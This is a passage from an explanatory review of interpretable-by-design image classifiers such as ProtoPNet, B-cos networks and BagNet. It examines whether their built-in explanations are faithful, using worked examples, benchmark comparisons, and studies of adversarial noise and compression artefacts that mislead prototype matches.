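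The same three researchers measured one part of this understanding in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026). They showed people a visualisation of an autoencoder feature and maps of where it mattered, then tested whether the participants could predict where the feature would respond in a new image. Features from self-supervised models, which learn without labels, and from large general-purpose models were consistently harder to predict than those from models trained on labelled images. Recent by-design models such as ProtoFM use backbones whose features are of these less predictable kinds, so their prototypes may rely on features that people find harder to understand.

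## Is an explanation faithful because the model computes it?

Supporters of by-design models often infer faithfulness from the architecture. They argue that an explanation can't misdescribe the computation that produced the prediction if it is part of that computation. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) states that being intrinsic is enough for an explanation to count as fully faithful. Its example is a decision set, a collection of if-then rules. The inference works there because the rules are the whole model, so someone who has read them knows every step from input to prediction.

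The argument carries over to an image classifier only if users see what the network computed, and if what they see covers enough of the computation to support the conclusions they draw from it.

### What the user sees and what the network computes

ProtoPNet computes a similarity of 6.499 for the woodpecker's head and adds it to the logit, but other software draws the rectangle around the head afterwards from a coarse grid. Similarly, a concept bottleneck model computes a value of 0.6 for a concept that people named "black wing".

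Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this split into their definition of a concept. They work on language models at the company Guide Labs, but the definition fits image classifiers too. A concept is a pair, consisting of a variable the model computes with and a description people read. They then list five conditions for inherent interpretability:

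- Nativeness: the variable is part of the computation.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes.
- Validity: training prepared the model for such interventions.
- Interpretation: the description accurately states what the variable encodes.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the output.

"Faithful by design" is an argument from nativeness to the other four, and none of them follows automatically.

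An explanation that the model itself computes still has an advantage. A probe can find a concept in a standard network's features even if the network never uses it, but in a concept bottleneck model, the weights show exactly how much each concept score counts towards the class.

### Exact from the scores onwards

Agreement also holds when the last layer is a weighted sum, as long as the intervention is on the scores. In the tanager example, "black wing" has a score of 0.6 and a weight of 1, so setting the score to 0 lowers the logit by exactly 0.6. Leakage doesn't change this. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Changing the variable still has the predicted effect, but its name describes only part of what it encodes. The design of Koh and colleagues' x-ray model doesn't guarantee such an exact breakdown, because its predictor is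 a small neural network in which the effect of one concept can depend on the others.

If someone repaints the wing in the photograph, the encoder recomputes all its scores, and the explanation doesn't indicate what they will be. The user could ask which pixels produced the original 0.6, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues point out that tracing a concept back to the image normally requires a post-hoc attribution, which may not be faithful either.

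Prototype networks also show the exact effect of changing a score, but not of changing the photograph. Lowering a similarity score by 1 lowers the logit by that prototype's weight. Covering the matching part of the photograph can have a different effect, because ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype. If the woodpecker's head scores 6.499, the next-best location scores 5, and the weight is 1, covering the head lowers the logit by 1.499 rather than the full 6.499. This assumes that covering the head leaves the features elsewhere unchanged, which the backbone's design doesn't guarantee.

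Critics of attention pointed to a similar gap. Attention is a weighted sum of internal features, so anyone can read its weights. But Madsen and colleagues explained in their 2024 paper that the network computing those features can mix or move information between words, so a large weight at one position needn't mean that the word there mattered. Presenting a location in a prototype network's feature grid as a patch of the photograph relies on the same assumption, that the feature at a position represents the input there.

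Some recent designs also guarantee which image region each term in the explanation depends on. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a vision transformer scores each part of an object and each pair of parts, and the logit is the exact sum of these scores. Each score depends only on the patches the explanation attributes it to, so if the division into parts stays the same, repainting the tail can't change the head's score. The explanation therefore reliably identifies the region behind each score, but it doesn't show how the network turned that region into features.

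A few strong prototype matches don't guarantee the predicted class, because the matches left out could favour another species. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) instead computes explanations made of internal features that together guarantee the prediction. A user still can't tell from these explanations how the pixels produced those features.

### A contribution of zero

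B-cos networks largely avoid this gap, because the matrix $W(x)$ covers every layer. But it is only loosely true that the model computes the explanation. In the two-layer example with the input $(3,4)$, the network computes 1.8 and 3.2 in the first layer and 3.61 in the second. The contributions that explain the 3.61, 1.07 and 2.54, are not part of that calculation and are calculated afterwards with a backward pass. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that they use backpropagation, as many post-hoc methods do. They call their explanations inherent because they designed the network for this particular form of backpropagation.

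The contributions are exact, but they may not predict what happens when the image changes. In the single unit with $x=(3,4)$, $\hat w=(1,0)$ and $B=2$, the second input contributes 0, yet deleting it raises the output from 1.8 to 3. This happens because the contributions are calculated with $W(x)$ at the original input, and the deletion changes $W(x)$.

*SIC* (2025) defends B-cos explanations by arguing that they satisfy the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for attributions. Its proof treats $W(x)$ as "effectively fixed" while the software computes the explanation. This is enough to prove completeness, the axiom that attributions add up to the output, because completeness can be checked with one input. But another axiom requires that if an input and a reference differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. With $(3,0)$ as the reference,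 the outputs are 1.8 and 3, yet the feature that differs has a contribution of 0. The proof misses this violation because it ignores how $W(x)$ changes between the two inputs.

### Exactness is not special to by-design models

A standard network can have an exact summary too. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth proved this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) for networks that have no biases and whose layers, such as ReLU and max-pooling, preserve scale. Doubling every input value doubles the output of such a network, so the gradient stays the same all the way from an all-zero image to the real one. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along this path, so it reduces to Input×Gradient, and the attributions add up to the logit.

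These summaries can fail in the same way. A ReLU unit with weights 1 and −1 and input $(4,3)$ outputs 1, and Input×Gradient attributes 4 to the first input and −3 to the second. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 1, not 4, because a ReLU's output can't go below zero.

A B-cos unit also doubles its output when its input doubles, so Hesse and colleagues' result applies to it and gives a second exact summary. For the unit above, the output is $x_1^2/\lVert x\rVert$ when $x_1$ is positive. Its gradient at $(3,4)$ is $(0.984,-0.288)$ if the cosine varies with the input. The table compares the two summaries with the effect of deleting each input on its own.

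| | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions (cosine held fixed) | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Input×Gradient (cosine allowed to vary) | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Fall in output after deleting that input | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The B-cos contributions match the effect of deleting the first input but not the second, while Input×Gradient nearly matches the effect for the second but not the first. No exact summary could match both, because its parts must add up to 1.8 and the deletion effects add up to 0.6. Its total error must therefore be at least 1.2, which is exactly the total error of each method here.

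Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, considered a more general condition than completeness: the attributions of any group of features should add up to the change in output from removing that group. Completeness requires this only for the group that contains every feature. They proved that the five methods they studied, including Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, meet the general condition only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't express how features interact.

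*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more negative result about complete methods that also satisfy a linearity axiom, such as Integrated Gradients. For moderately rich classes of model, many pairs of models have the same attributions for an input but behave quite differently near it. Someone who sees only the attributions therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature matters at all. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't directly cover B-cos contributions, which exist only for B-cos networks, but the unit shows that the same mistake is possible with them.

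Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs instead. This procedure uses only the model's inputs and outputs, but it correctly measures the effects of the tested changes, as in the bottom row of the table. An explanation therefore doesn't have to be part of the model's computation to predict the effects of interventions, and even an exact summary of that computation can fail to predict them.

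### What alignment adds

Groß and colleagues defend B-cos networks by arguing that the decomposition has "genuine interpretive content beyond formal exactness", because its entries measure how well the weights match the input. A ReLU network allows a similar decomposition, but its weights generally have no such meaning.

This reply supports the claim that people can read a B-cos summary, which is an advantage over an exact summary that looks like noise, but it gives only limited support to the claim that the summary predicts interventions. Suppose the unit's weights are $(0.6,0.8)$, in perfect alignment with $(3,4)$. The output is 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Deleting the first input lowers the output by 2.44, and deleting the second lowers it by 3.92. The contributions now have the right signs and order, but both are too small. They are accurate for tiny changes to the input, because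 the cosine is at its maximum and barely changes. Better alignment can thus make the contributions more predictive, but how much it helps in a trained network depends on how well the weights align, which the architecture does not determine.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "faithful" for three different properties. The parts of an explanation may add up exactly to the class score. The explanation may let readers predict how the output would change if the image or an internal score changed. Or it may accurately describe the intermediate steps the network computed to reach its answer.

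When Böhle and colleagues call $W(x)$ faithful, they mean that it summarizes the model's computation exactly. Multiplying all the layers into one matrix produces this summary but discards the order of the steps. A contribution map for "school bus" doesn't show whether the network detected wheels or a yellow surface in its intermediate layers, although users can explain internal features separately. ProtoPNet's table of matches accurately describes the comparison with prototypes and the weighted sum, but not the many layers before them.

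*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models, defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The proposed test compares the observer's predictions with and without the explanation. This test differs from asking whether explanations help people do a task. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the model's errors from the highlights without learning anything about how it works.

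Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process, which is closest to an account of the steps. But they found that some existing tests assume that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Similarly, an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues requires identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Such networks respond identically to every change of input, so the axiom is sensible when an explanation is meant to predict the effects of interventions. It is wrong for an account of the steps, because two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

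Deletion tests measure how well an explanation predicts the effects of interventions. They assume that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. In a B-cos unit, however, the inputs interact through the length of the input vector. Deletion tests also assume that the altered image is a fair test of the model. B-cos networks encode every pixel as six numbers that sum to 3, so no real image contains a pixel of six zeros. If the model responds unexpectedly to such a pixel, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

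### Comparing explanations and comparing models

An experiment on faithfulness can compare two explanations of one model, or two models that each have their own explanation. Böhle and colleagues made both comparisons, using B-cos networks and their standard counterparts.

When two explanation methods are compared on the same model, a difference in scores must come from the explanations or from the test. If the contribution map predicts the effect of deletions better than Grad-CAM does on the same B-cos network, a user of that network has reason to prefer the contribution map. This doesn't show that a B-cos network is easier to explain than a ResNet, or how well Grad-CAM would do on a ResNet.

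Someone choosing between a B-cos network with its contribution map and a ResNet with the best post-hoc method can compare how faithful their explanations are. If the B-cos network did better, that would be a good reason to adopt it, other things being equal, but it wouldn't show that the explanation was better because it was built in. Post-hoc explanations can also be faithful when the model is simple. For example, Ancona and colleagues' result implies that Input×Gradient correctly predicts the effect of every deletion on a simple linear classifier's output, so this post-hoc method would get a perfect score because of the model's simplicity.

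Running the same post-hoc method on both models helps separate these causes. Böhle and colleagues tested whether the maps pointed to the right part of the image, and found that most post-hoc methods also did better on B-cos networks than on the standard ones. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from the network rather than the explanation method.

The test must also be fair to both models. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, point out that the usual deletion test, which removes more and more of the image and tracks the output, isn't suitable, since one network's scores may fall faster than another's only because its outputs are scaled differently. They instead delete one patch at a time and check whether the attributions rank the patches in the same order as the resulting falls in the logit. The ranking doesn't depend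 on the size of the falls, so networks with differently scaled outputs can be compared. This method still tests only single deletions, and they accept that no simplified explanation is uniquely correct, because only the full model describes its own computation exactly.

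## Do built-in explanations score higher than post-hoc ones?

In direct comparisons, built-in explanations have usually scored higher than post-hoc ones, by margins ranging from negligible to very large. Most of the evidence comes from three pre-2025 tests: the grid pointing game, the in-domain single-deletion score and FunnyBirds. In 2025, a group including two of the designers of B-cos networks showed that the largest lead depends heavily on the loss function used to train a network's last layer.

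### The grid pointing game

Nobody knows beforehand which pixels of an ordinary photograph a classifier relies on, so there is no correct attribution map to compare others with. The grid pointing game avoids this problem with an artificial picture in which the evidence for each class should be in a known place. Researchers arrange photographs of nine different classes in a 3 by 3 grid, run the classifier on the whole grid, and make an attribution map for each of the nine class scores. If the top-left photograph shows a goldfish, the map for "goldfish" should put its positive attribution in the top-left cell. The score is the share that falls there:

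$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{positive attribution in the correct cell}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}.$$

A map with 8 units of attribution in the goldfish's cell and 2 elsewhere scores 80%. A map that spreads its attribution evenly across the nine cells scores about 11%.

Böhle and colleagues built 500 grids from images that the networks classified correctly and with the most confidence. The built-in map of a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2%, while Integrated Gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on a standard ResNet-50. Switching from Integrated Gradients to the built-in map on the B-cos network accounts for 32.7 points of the 63.3-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. Switching from the standard network to the B-cos network under Integrated Gradients accounts for the other 30.6.

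The pattern held for all 11 convolutional architectures trained on the usual schedule. The built-in maps scored between 86% and 93%, beating Integrated Gradients on the same network by 26 to 49 points.

However, Integrated Gradients is a fairly weak baseline in this test, and Grad-CAM also did well. Böhle and colleagues object that Grad-CAM explains only a fraction of the network and gives much coarser maps. Both objections are fair, but the test doesn't measure either fault, since a shapeless blob that fills the correct cell scores 100%.

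The game can even penalise a map for being accurate. If the "goldfish" logit gets a little support from a neighbouring photograph, a map that shows this loses points. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They found that B-cos maps scored higher still when trimmed to the pixels with the largest contributions, although these maps no longer summarise the logit exactly.

Localisation scores also vary within the B-cos family, even though the method for computing the built-in map is the same. A longer training schedule made the B-cos ResNet-50 more accurate but lowered its score to 86.2%, and a newer architecture, ConvNeXt-Tiny, reached only 69.6% on that schedule. For vision transformers, Böhle and colleagues used 2 by 2 grids, where an evenly spread map scores 25%. A B-cos transformer of the common "base" size scored 74.6%, and adding four convolutional layers before the transformer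 raised the score to 86.5%.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues introduced the in-domain single-deletion score in 2024 to compare different networks fairly. They divide each ImageNet test image into 16 squares and blank out one square at a time. They then rank the squares twice, once by how much the correct class's logit falls and once by total attribution. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, averaged over all images. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

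Hesse and colleagues first fine-tuned each network for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) so that blank squares would not be new to it in the test. Half of the training images had one randomly chosen square missing. The test compares each complete image with 16 incomplete ones, so complete and incomplete images also count equally there. The test's name includes "in-domain" because the training and test images match in this way.

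An earlier protocol called ROAR also retrains the network, but on images without the pixels that an explanation ranked highest. The shape of the missing area can then reveal the class, as a fish-shaped hole would, and each explanation method needs its own retrained network. A randomly placed square contains no information about the class, and one fine-tuned network can be used for every method.

The fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on complete images, except for BagNet, which gained four points, but it helped the networks classify images with missing squares. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the most damaging square from each image, fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 42% to 54%. The B-cos ResNet-50 improved less, from 34% to 38%, so blank squares may still have affected it more than the others.

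BagNet's built-in map scored 0.797 and the B-cos map 0.314. The best post-hoc method on a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.255. It was a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from random noise instead of a black image. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, ordinary Integrated Gradients 0.196, RISE 0.131 and Input×Gradient 0.070.

Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that by-design models beat standard ones by a large margin holds for BagNet but not for the B-cos network, which leads the best post-hoc method by only 0.06. The B-cos network's correlation of 0.314 is also low, so its map often ranks squares in the wrong order of importance. This fits the example of the single B-cos unit, whose exact contributions didn't predict the effects of deletions.

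The comparison also changes the network along with the explanation, and Hesse and colleagues found that the network affects the score considerably. Post-hoc methods generally scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. Deeper and wider ResNets scored lower, and the networks with the best scores tended to be less accurate. Removing batch normalisation from a standard ResNet-50 raised every tested method's score, and removing the remaining bias terms as well raised almost all of them further. B-cos networks also lack bias terms, so part of their small lead could come from that rather than from the alignment of their weights.

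### Why BagNet suits the deletion test

BagNet is a convolutional network that computes features separately for small pieces of an image, which are 33 by 33 pixels in the version that Hesse and colleagues used for their synthetic birds. A linear classifier turns each piece's features into class scores, and the logit for each class is its average score over all the pieces. The built-in explanation is the map of the individual pieces' scores.

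Suppose an image has four non-overlapping pieces that score 8, 4, 2 and 2 for "goldfish". The logit is the average score, 4, and the explanation assigns $8/4=2$ of it to the first piece. If a blank piece scores 0, blanking out the first piece lowers the logit by 2. If a blank piece scores 1, the logit falls by $(8-1)/4=1.75$. The ranking of the pieces is the same in both cases because the same blank score replaces whichever piece is removed. An idealised BagNet would therefore get a perfect rank correlation.

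A real BagNet's pieces overlap, so a blank square also covers parts of pieces that extend beyond it, which is one reason the score is 0.797 rather than 1. In a ResNet or a B-cos network, each late feature can depend on most of the image. Deleting the fish's tail may therefore change how the network responds to its head, and an attribution map has only one number per pixel to represent that interaction.

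The deletion test assumes that the parts of an image matter independently, and BagNet's design nearly satisfies that assumption. Its score is good evidence that its map predicts the effects of deletions, but it doesn't show that the deep network inside BagNet, which computes the features of each piece of the image, is easier to follow than a ResNet. Because it treats the pieces independently, BagNet also can't use the arrangement of parts that are too far apart to fit in one piece.

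### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided blank squares by generating their own images of birds. Each of the 50 invented species has a particular combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen from 26 part designs. The software draws the birds from varying angles, in varying light, with random objects in the background. It can also redraw the same scene without the beak, which leaves a natural-looking bird instead of a hole in the image. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, each labelled with every species it could still belong to.

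The birds make it possible to compare heat maps with other kinds of explanation, provided that each can be translated into an importance for each part. For a heat map, the researchers add up the attribution inside the part's outline. They then average three scores that run from 0 to 1:

- Completeness measures whether the explanation picks out the parts that matter. Removing the chosen parts should change the prediction, and keeping only those parts should preserve it. An explanation loses points for picking parts whose removal makes almost no difference.
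- Correctness is the single-deletion test applied to parts. The rank correlation $\rho$ becomes $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\rho$, so a random ranking scores about 0.5.
- Contrastivity measures whether explanations for different species differ in the right way. If a bird shares its beak and tail with one species and its wings and feet with another, the map for the first species should give the beak and tail more weight than the map for the second does. Guessing again scores about 0.5.

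BagNet had the highest mean score, 0.90. The B-cos network scored 0.82 and Integrated Gradients on a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.81, effectively a tie because retraining a network with a different random seed moved the mean by up to 0.04. But the B-cos map scored higher on correctness (0.69 against 0.59), while Integrated Gradients scored higher on contrastivity (0.98 against 0.89). Correctness is the property closest to the ImageNet deletion test, and the B-cos map is ahead of Integrated Gradients on it in both studies.

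Switching from one standard network to another changed the score more than switching to a by-design network. Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, scored 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.86 on VGG-16, an old standard network. The VGG-16 score was higher than that of the by-design B-cos network. A post-hoc method made for vision transformers also reached 0.86.

Hesse and colleagues warn against ranking methods by their mean score, particularly across different kinds of explanation. For example, the benchmark treats LIME's explanation as an unranked list of relevant regions, so LIME gets zero for correctness and contrastivity. Its mean is therefore about 0.3, although its completeness is between 0.86 and 0.91.

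*ConEx* (2026) still uses the benchmark to compare post-hoc methods instead of deleting pixels, which gives the network unfamiliar images. *SIC* reports that its own by-design classifier averages 0.88 on the benchmark, just below BagNet.

### ProtoPNet's score and its correction

ProtoPNet had the lowest mean score among the by-design models, at 0.48. Its correctness score was 0.24, below the score of about 0.5 expected from an uninformative explanation. This corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, which means the explanation tended to rank the parts in reverse order of importance. Turbé and colleagues note that ProtoPNet was the only prototype network among the benchmark's 24 combinations of model and explanation, so the benchmark's results for prototype networks come from this one model.

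Opłatek and colleagues questioned how the benchmark converted prototypes into importance scores. It gave the whole of each ProtoPNet rectangle the same score, the prototype's highest similarity multiplied by its weight. If a rectangle was too large, parts of the image that didn't activate the prototype were also scored as important. They used the weighted sum of the similarity maps instead, which treats ProtoPNet more like the models whose built-in explanations are heat maps.

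They wrote their paper before the benchmark's code for ProtoPNet was public, so they had to rebuild the experiment. When the official code appeared, they found an error in it. Correcting it raised correctness from 0.24 to 0.75 with the original rectangles, and switching to similarity maps raised it to 0.83. The error therefore affected the score much more than the use of rectangles, which they had originally blamed.

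The table compares the corrected ProtoPNet scores with results from the original benchmark. The means in the last two rows are calculated from the corrected component scores.

| Model and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, built-in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
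| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, rectangles, original | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ProtoPNet, rectangles, corrected | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, similarity maps, corrected | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

With similarity maps, ProtoPNet has a higher correctness score than any combination in the original benchmark, but its contrastivity is still weak, not far above chance. The correction has spread slowly, and *SIC* still reported the old figure of 0.24 in 2025.

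Hesse and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet's matches without relying on these scores. Of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched to prototypes, only 510 had a part, such as a beak, in common with the prototype. About 26% of the patches touched none of the five bird parts that the researchers could remove, and 18.5% contained four or five of them. A user who sees a wing paired with a foot learns little from the comparison. The patches are the same rough rectangles, so some mismatches may come from how they are drawn and not from the match itself, but ProtoPNet normally shows users these rectangles.

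### Retraining only the last layer

The B-cos networks in these comparisons differ from the standard networks in loss function as well as architecture. Böhle and colleagues trained theirs with binary cross-entropy, which is computed for each class separately. Standard classifiers usually use softmax cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between the logits. In *How to Probe* (2025), Gairola, Böhle and colleagues tested how much the choice of loss matters by freezing trained backbones and training only a new final layer, once with each loss.

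Two softmax classifiers can give the same probabilities but different attribution maps, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probability. Training therefore doesn't favor the classifier with the better map. Suppose a picture has a goldfish on the left and a fire engine on the right, and the backbone has one feature for each, both with the value 1. A classifier could give the "goldfish" class weights of 2 for the fish feature and 0 for the engine feature, and the "fire engine" class the reverse. Both logits are 2, and each comes entirely from the correct side, so the pointing score is 100%. If 3 is added to every weight, both logits rise to 8 and the probabilities stay the same, but only 5 of the 8 units for "goldfish" come from the fish, so the pointing score falls to 62.5%.

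Gairola and colleagues constructed a real pair of this kind, with final layers that give the same predictions for every image. Their maps scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid pointing game. Both sets of maps may still be accurate, since they explain different logits. But a score that changes this much while the predictions stay the same can't measure how well someone understands those predictions. Binary cross-entropy largely removes the freedom to change the logits without changing the predictions, because raising the logit of an incorrect class increases the loss.

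The table shows their grid pointing scores for backbones trained on labelled images. The scores depend on the details of the set-up, so they are best compared with each other and not with those of earlier studies.

| Network and explanation | Final layer trained with softmax cross-entropy | Final layer trained with binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos ResNet-50, built-in | 15% | 87% |
| B-cos ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 24% | 86% |
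| B-cos ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 14% | 72% |
| B-cos ResNet-50, Input×Gradient | 15% | 65% |
| Standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 16% | 42% |
| Standard ResNet-50, layer-wise relevance propagation | 9% | 32% |
| Standard ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 14% | 28% |
| Standard ResNet-50, Input×Gradient | 10% | 18% |

Changing the loss for one layer raised the built-in explanation's score from 15% to 87%, the highest in the table, while the network's accuracy changed by about one percentage point. The B-cos architecture is therefore not enough by itself to produce a well-localised map. Integrated Gradients scored within a point of the built-in map on the same network, which weakens the case for choosing the built-in map over post-hoc methods.

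The standard ResNet-50 improved too, without becoming less accurate, but its best score was only 42%. The difference in loss function therefore explains some, but not most, of the B-cos network's lead, at least for these backbones. Gairola and colleagues replaced only the last layer, so the table doesn't show how a standard network would score if its backbone had also been trained with binary cross-entropy.

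Built-in explanations mostly lost their lead when the backbone was trained without labels. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a post-hoc method that passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. On a standard backbone trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, this method's explanations improved from 52% to 92% when the final layer was trained with binary cross-entropy. The built-in explanations of a B-cos network trained in the same way improved from 43% to 80%. With a second label-free training method, post-hoc explanations scored 80% and built-in ones 81%. With a third, they scored 66% and 71%.

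Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the final layer is trained affects explanations more than how the backbone was trained, but their figures for standard networks don't fully support this. When the final layer was trained with the better loss, relevance propagation scored 32% on the backbone trained with labels, 51% on CLIP and 92% on DINO.

The new loss does not help every post-hoc method. On standard backbones trained without labels, Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient did not consistently improve. In a deletion test that removed the least important pixels first, only relevance propagation consistently did better on standard networks with the new loss. A developer can thus improve some post-hoc maps of a standard network with little effort, but has to check that the chosen method benefits.

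The two approaches can also be combined. Gairola and colleagues replaced the single final layer on a frozen standard DINO backbone with three B-cos layers. This raised the pointing score of Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89% and classification accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Stacking ordinary layers instead also improved accuracy but didn't reliably improve the explanation maps on ImageNet.

### Unfamiliar pictures

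The pointing game assumes that a network classifies each photograph in a grid of nine much as it would on its own, even though such a grid is unlike anything in ImageNet. This is plausible for a convolutional network, because its filters each cover only a small neighbourhood. In a vision transformer, attention connects every patch with every other, so the photographs affect each other in every layer. Böhle and colleagues therefore ran their transformers on overlapping windows of the grid, each the size of a normal image.

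Using only the most confidently classified images makes the assumption more likely to hold but the test less representative. Hesse and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier deletion test, in which Böhle and colleagues used only the 250 most confidently classified images. The same objection applies to the grids.

Results on grids also don't fully carry over to normal photographs. Gairola and colleagues measured how much of each map fell inside the annotators' box around the object. For one post-hoc method on a standard vision transformer, the better loss raised the grid score by 15.7 points but the box score by less than two points. The box test is imperfect too, because a network may legitimately use something outside the box.

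The results of deletion tests depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four standard networks to recognise defects on maps of silicon wafers. They set pixels to zero in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of each network's confidence, which is low when confidence falls quickly. A vision transformer explained by Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, scored 0.21. The other three networks, explained by Grad-CAM, scored between 0.43 and 0.53. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order of the networks reversed.

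Jia and colleagues had expected explanations to do better the more directly they draw on the operations the model uses to decide, which is close to the usual argument for built-in explanations. The scores with zeroed pixels fit this idea, although differences in resolution may have contributed. One of the Grad-CAM maps had only 2 by 2 cells, too few to rank individual pixels well. But RISE, which uses nothing inside the network, then beat all the other methods, with scores of about 0.1 on every network. It also had an advantage, because its random masking is very similar to the deletion test.

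In the ImageNet test, Hesse and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on each kind of replacement for the deleted squares. Using noise or a blur then left the ranking of methods almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking. Without the fine-tuning, Grad-CAM overtook the best version of Integrated Gradients, by 0.342 to 0.261. An ordinary deletion test evidently measures, in part, how the network reacts to damaged pictures, which can raise or lower a by-design model's score as easily as a standard model's.

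## Can prototype explanations mislead?

When a prototype network matches part of a new photograph to a prototype, most users would conclude that the patches are visibly alike, that the pixels inside the rectangle produced the score, and that the prediction depended on that prototype. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. For example, when ProtoPNet matched wings with feet on the FunnyBirds images, the cause could have been a similarity measure that differs from human judgment or a misplaced rectangle, and these faults need different fixes.

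### Similarity that people can't see

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a ProtoPNet explanation makes sense only if the network and a person agree about which patches look alike. In two experiments on the CUB bird dataset, they tested whether patches with a high similarity score necessarily look alike to people, and whether patches that look alike to people get similar scores.

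In the first experiment, the researchers started with a photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the bird's head. They then searched for faint noise that would lower the prototype's score on the head and raise it on the stomach, without changing any colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered photograph looked the same to a person, and the network still predicted the right species, but the explanation now matched the head prototype to the stomach with a high score.

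Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the attack on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying to move any of the five best-matching prototypes to a different place. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93% with a ResNet-34. Such noise has to be added deliberately, and similar noise also fools ordinary classifiers. The attack shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance, but it gives little evidence of how often everyday photographs produce absurd matches.

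The other experiment tested a problem more likely to occur in practice. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint artefacts. The researchers heavily compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as if the pictures had come from two sources with different settings. They then showed the trained network test photographs of those species with and without compression. People can barely tell the two versions apart, but removing the artefacts sharply lowered the score of the best-matching prototype and changed which prototypes matched best.

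Half of the 200 species had compressed images, and the network learned to use the compression artefacts as a clue to the species. With the ResNet-18 backbone, accuracy over all 200 species fell from 80.2% to 44.8% when the test images were no longer compressed, so accuracy on the affected half must have fallen by about 70 percentage points. A user would have seen a patch of a bird matched to a similar patch of the same species, with no sign that compression mattered. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where few people could tell from the patches that something was wrong.

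They tried a remedy for each problem. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately harmful noise to the training images, cut the success rate of the stomach attack on ResNet-18 from 99.5% to 34%, but it also cut accuracy on clean photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, worked better against the JPEG problem. ResNet-18 then scored 74.7% with the artefacts and 76.3% without them, and its similarity scores became steadier, though not completely stable. This remedy sacrifices little accuracy, but someone must first suspect that compression is a problem.

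### Training for human-like similarity

Another response is to tell the user in what respect two patches match. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much visual characteristics such as colour and shape contribute to each match. The method alters one characteristic of the image and records how the similarity score changes. If the score drops sharply when the hue is shifted, the match depended on colour. Because the alteration covers the whole image, the result doesn't depend on where the software draws the rectangle. The method can explain a puzzling match, but it doesn't change how the network computes similarity.

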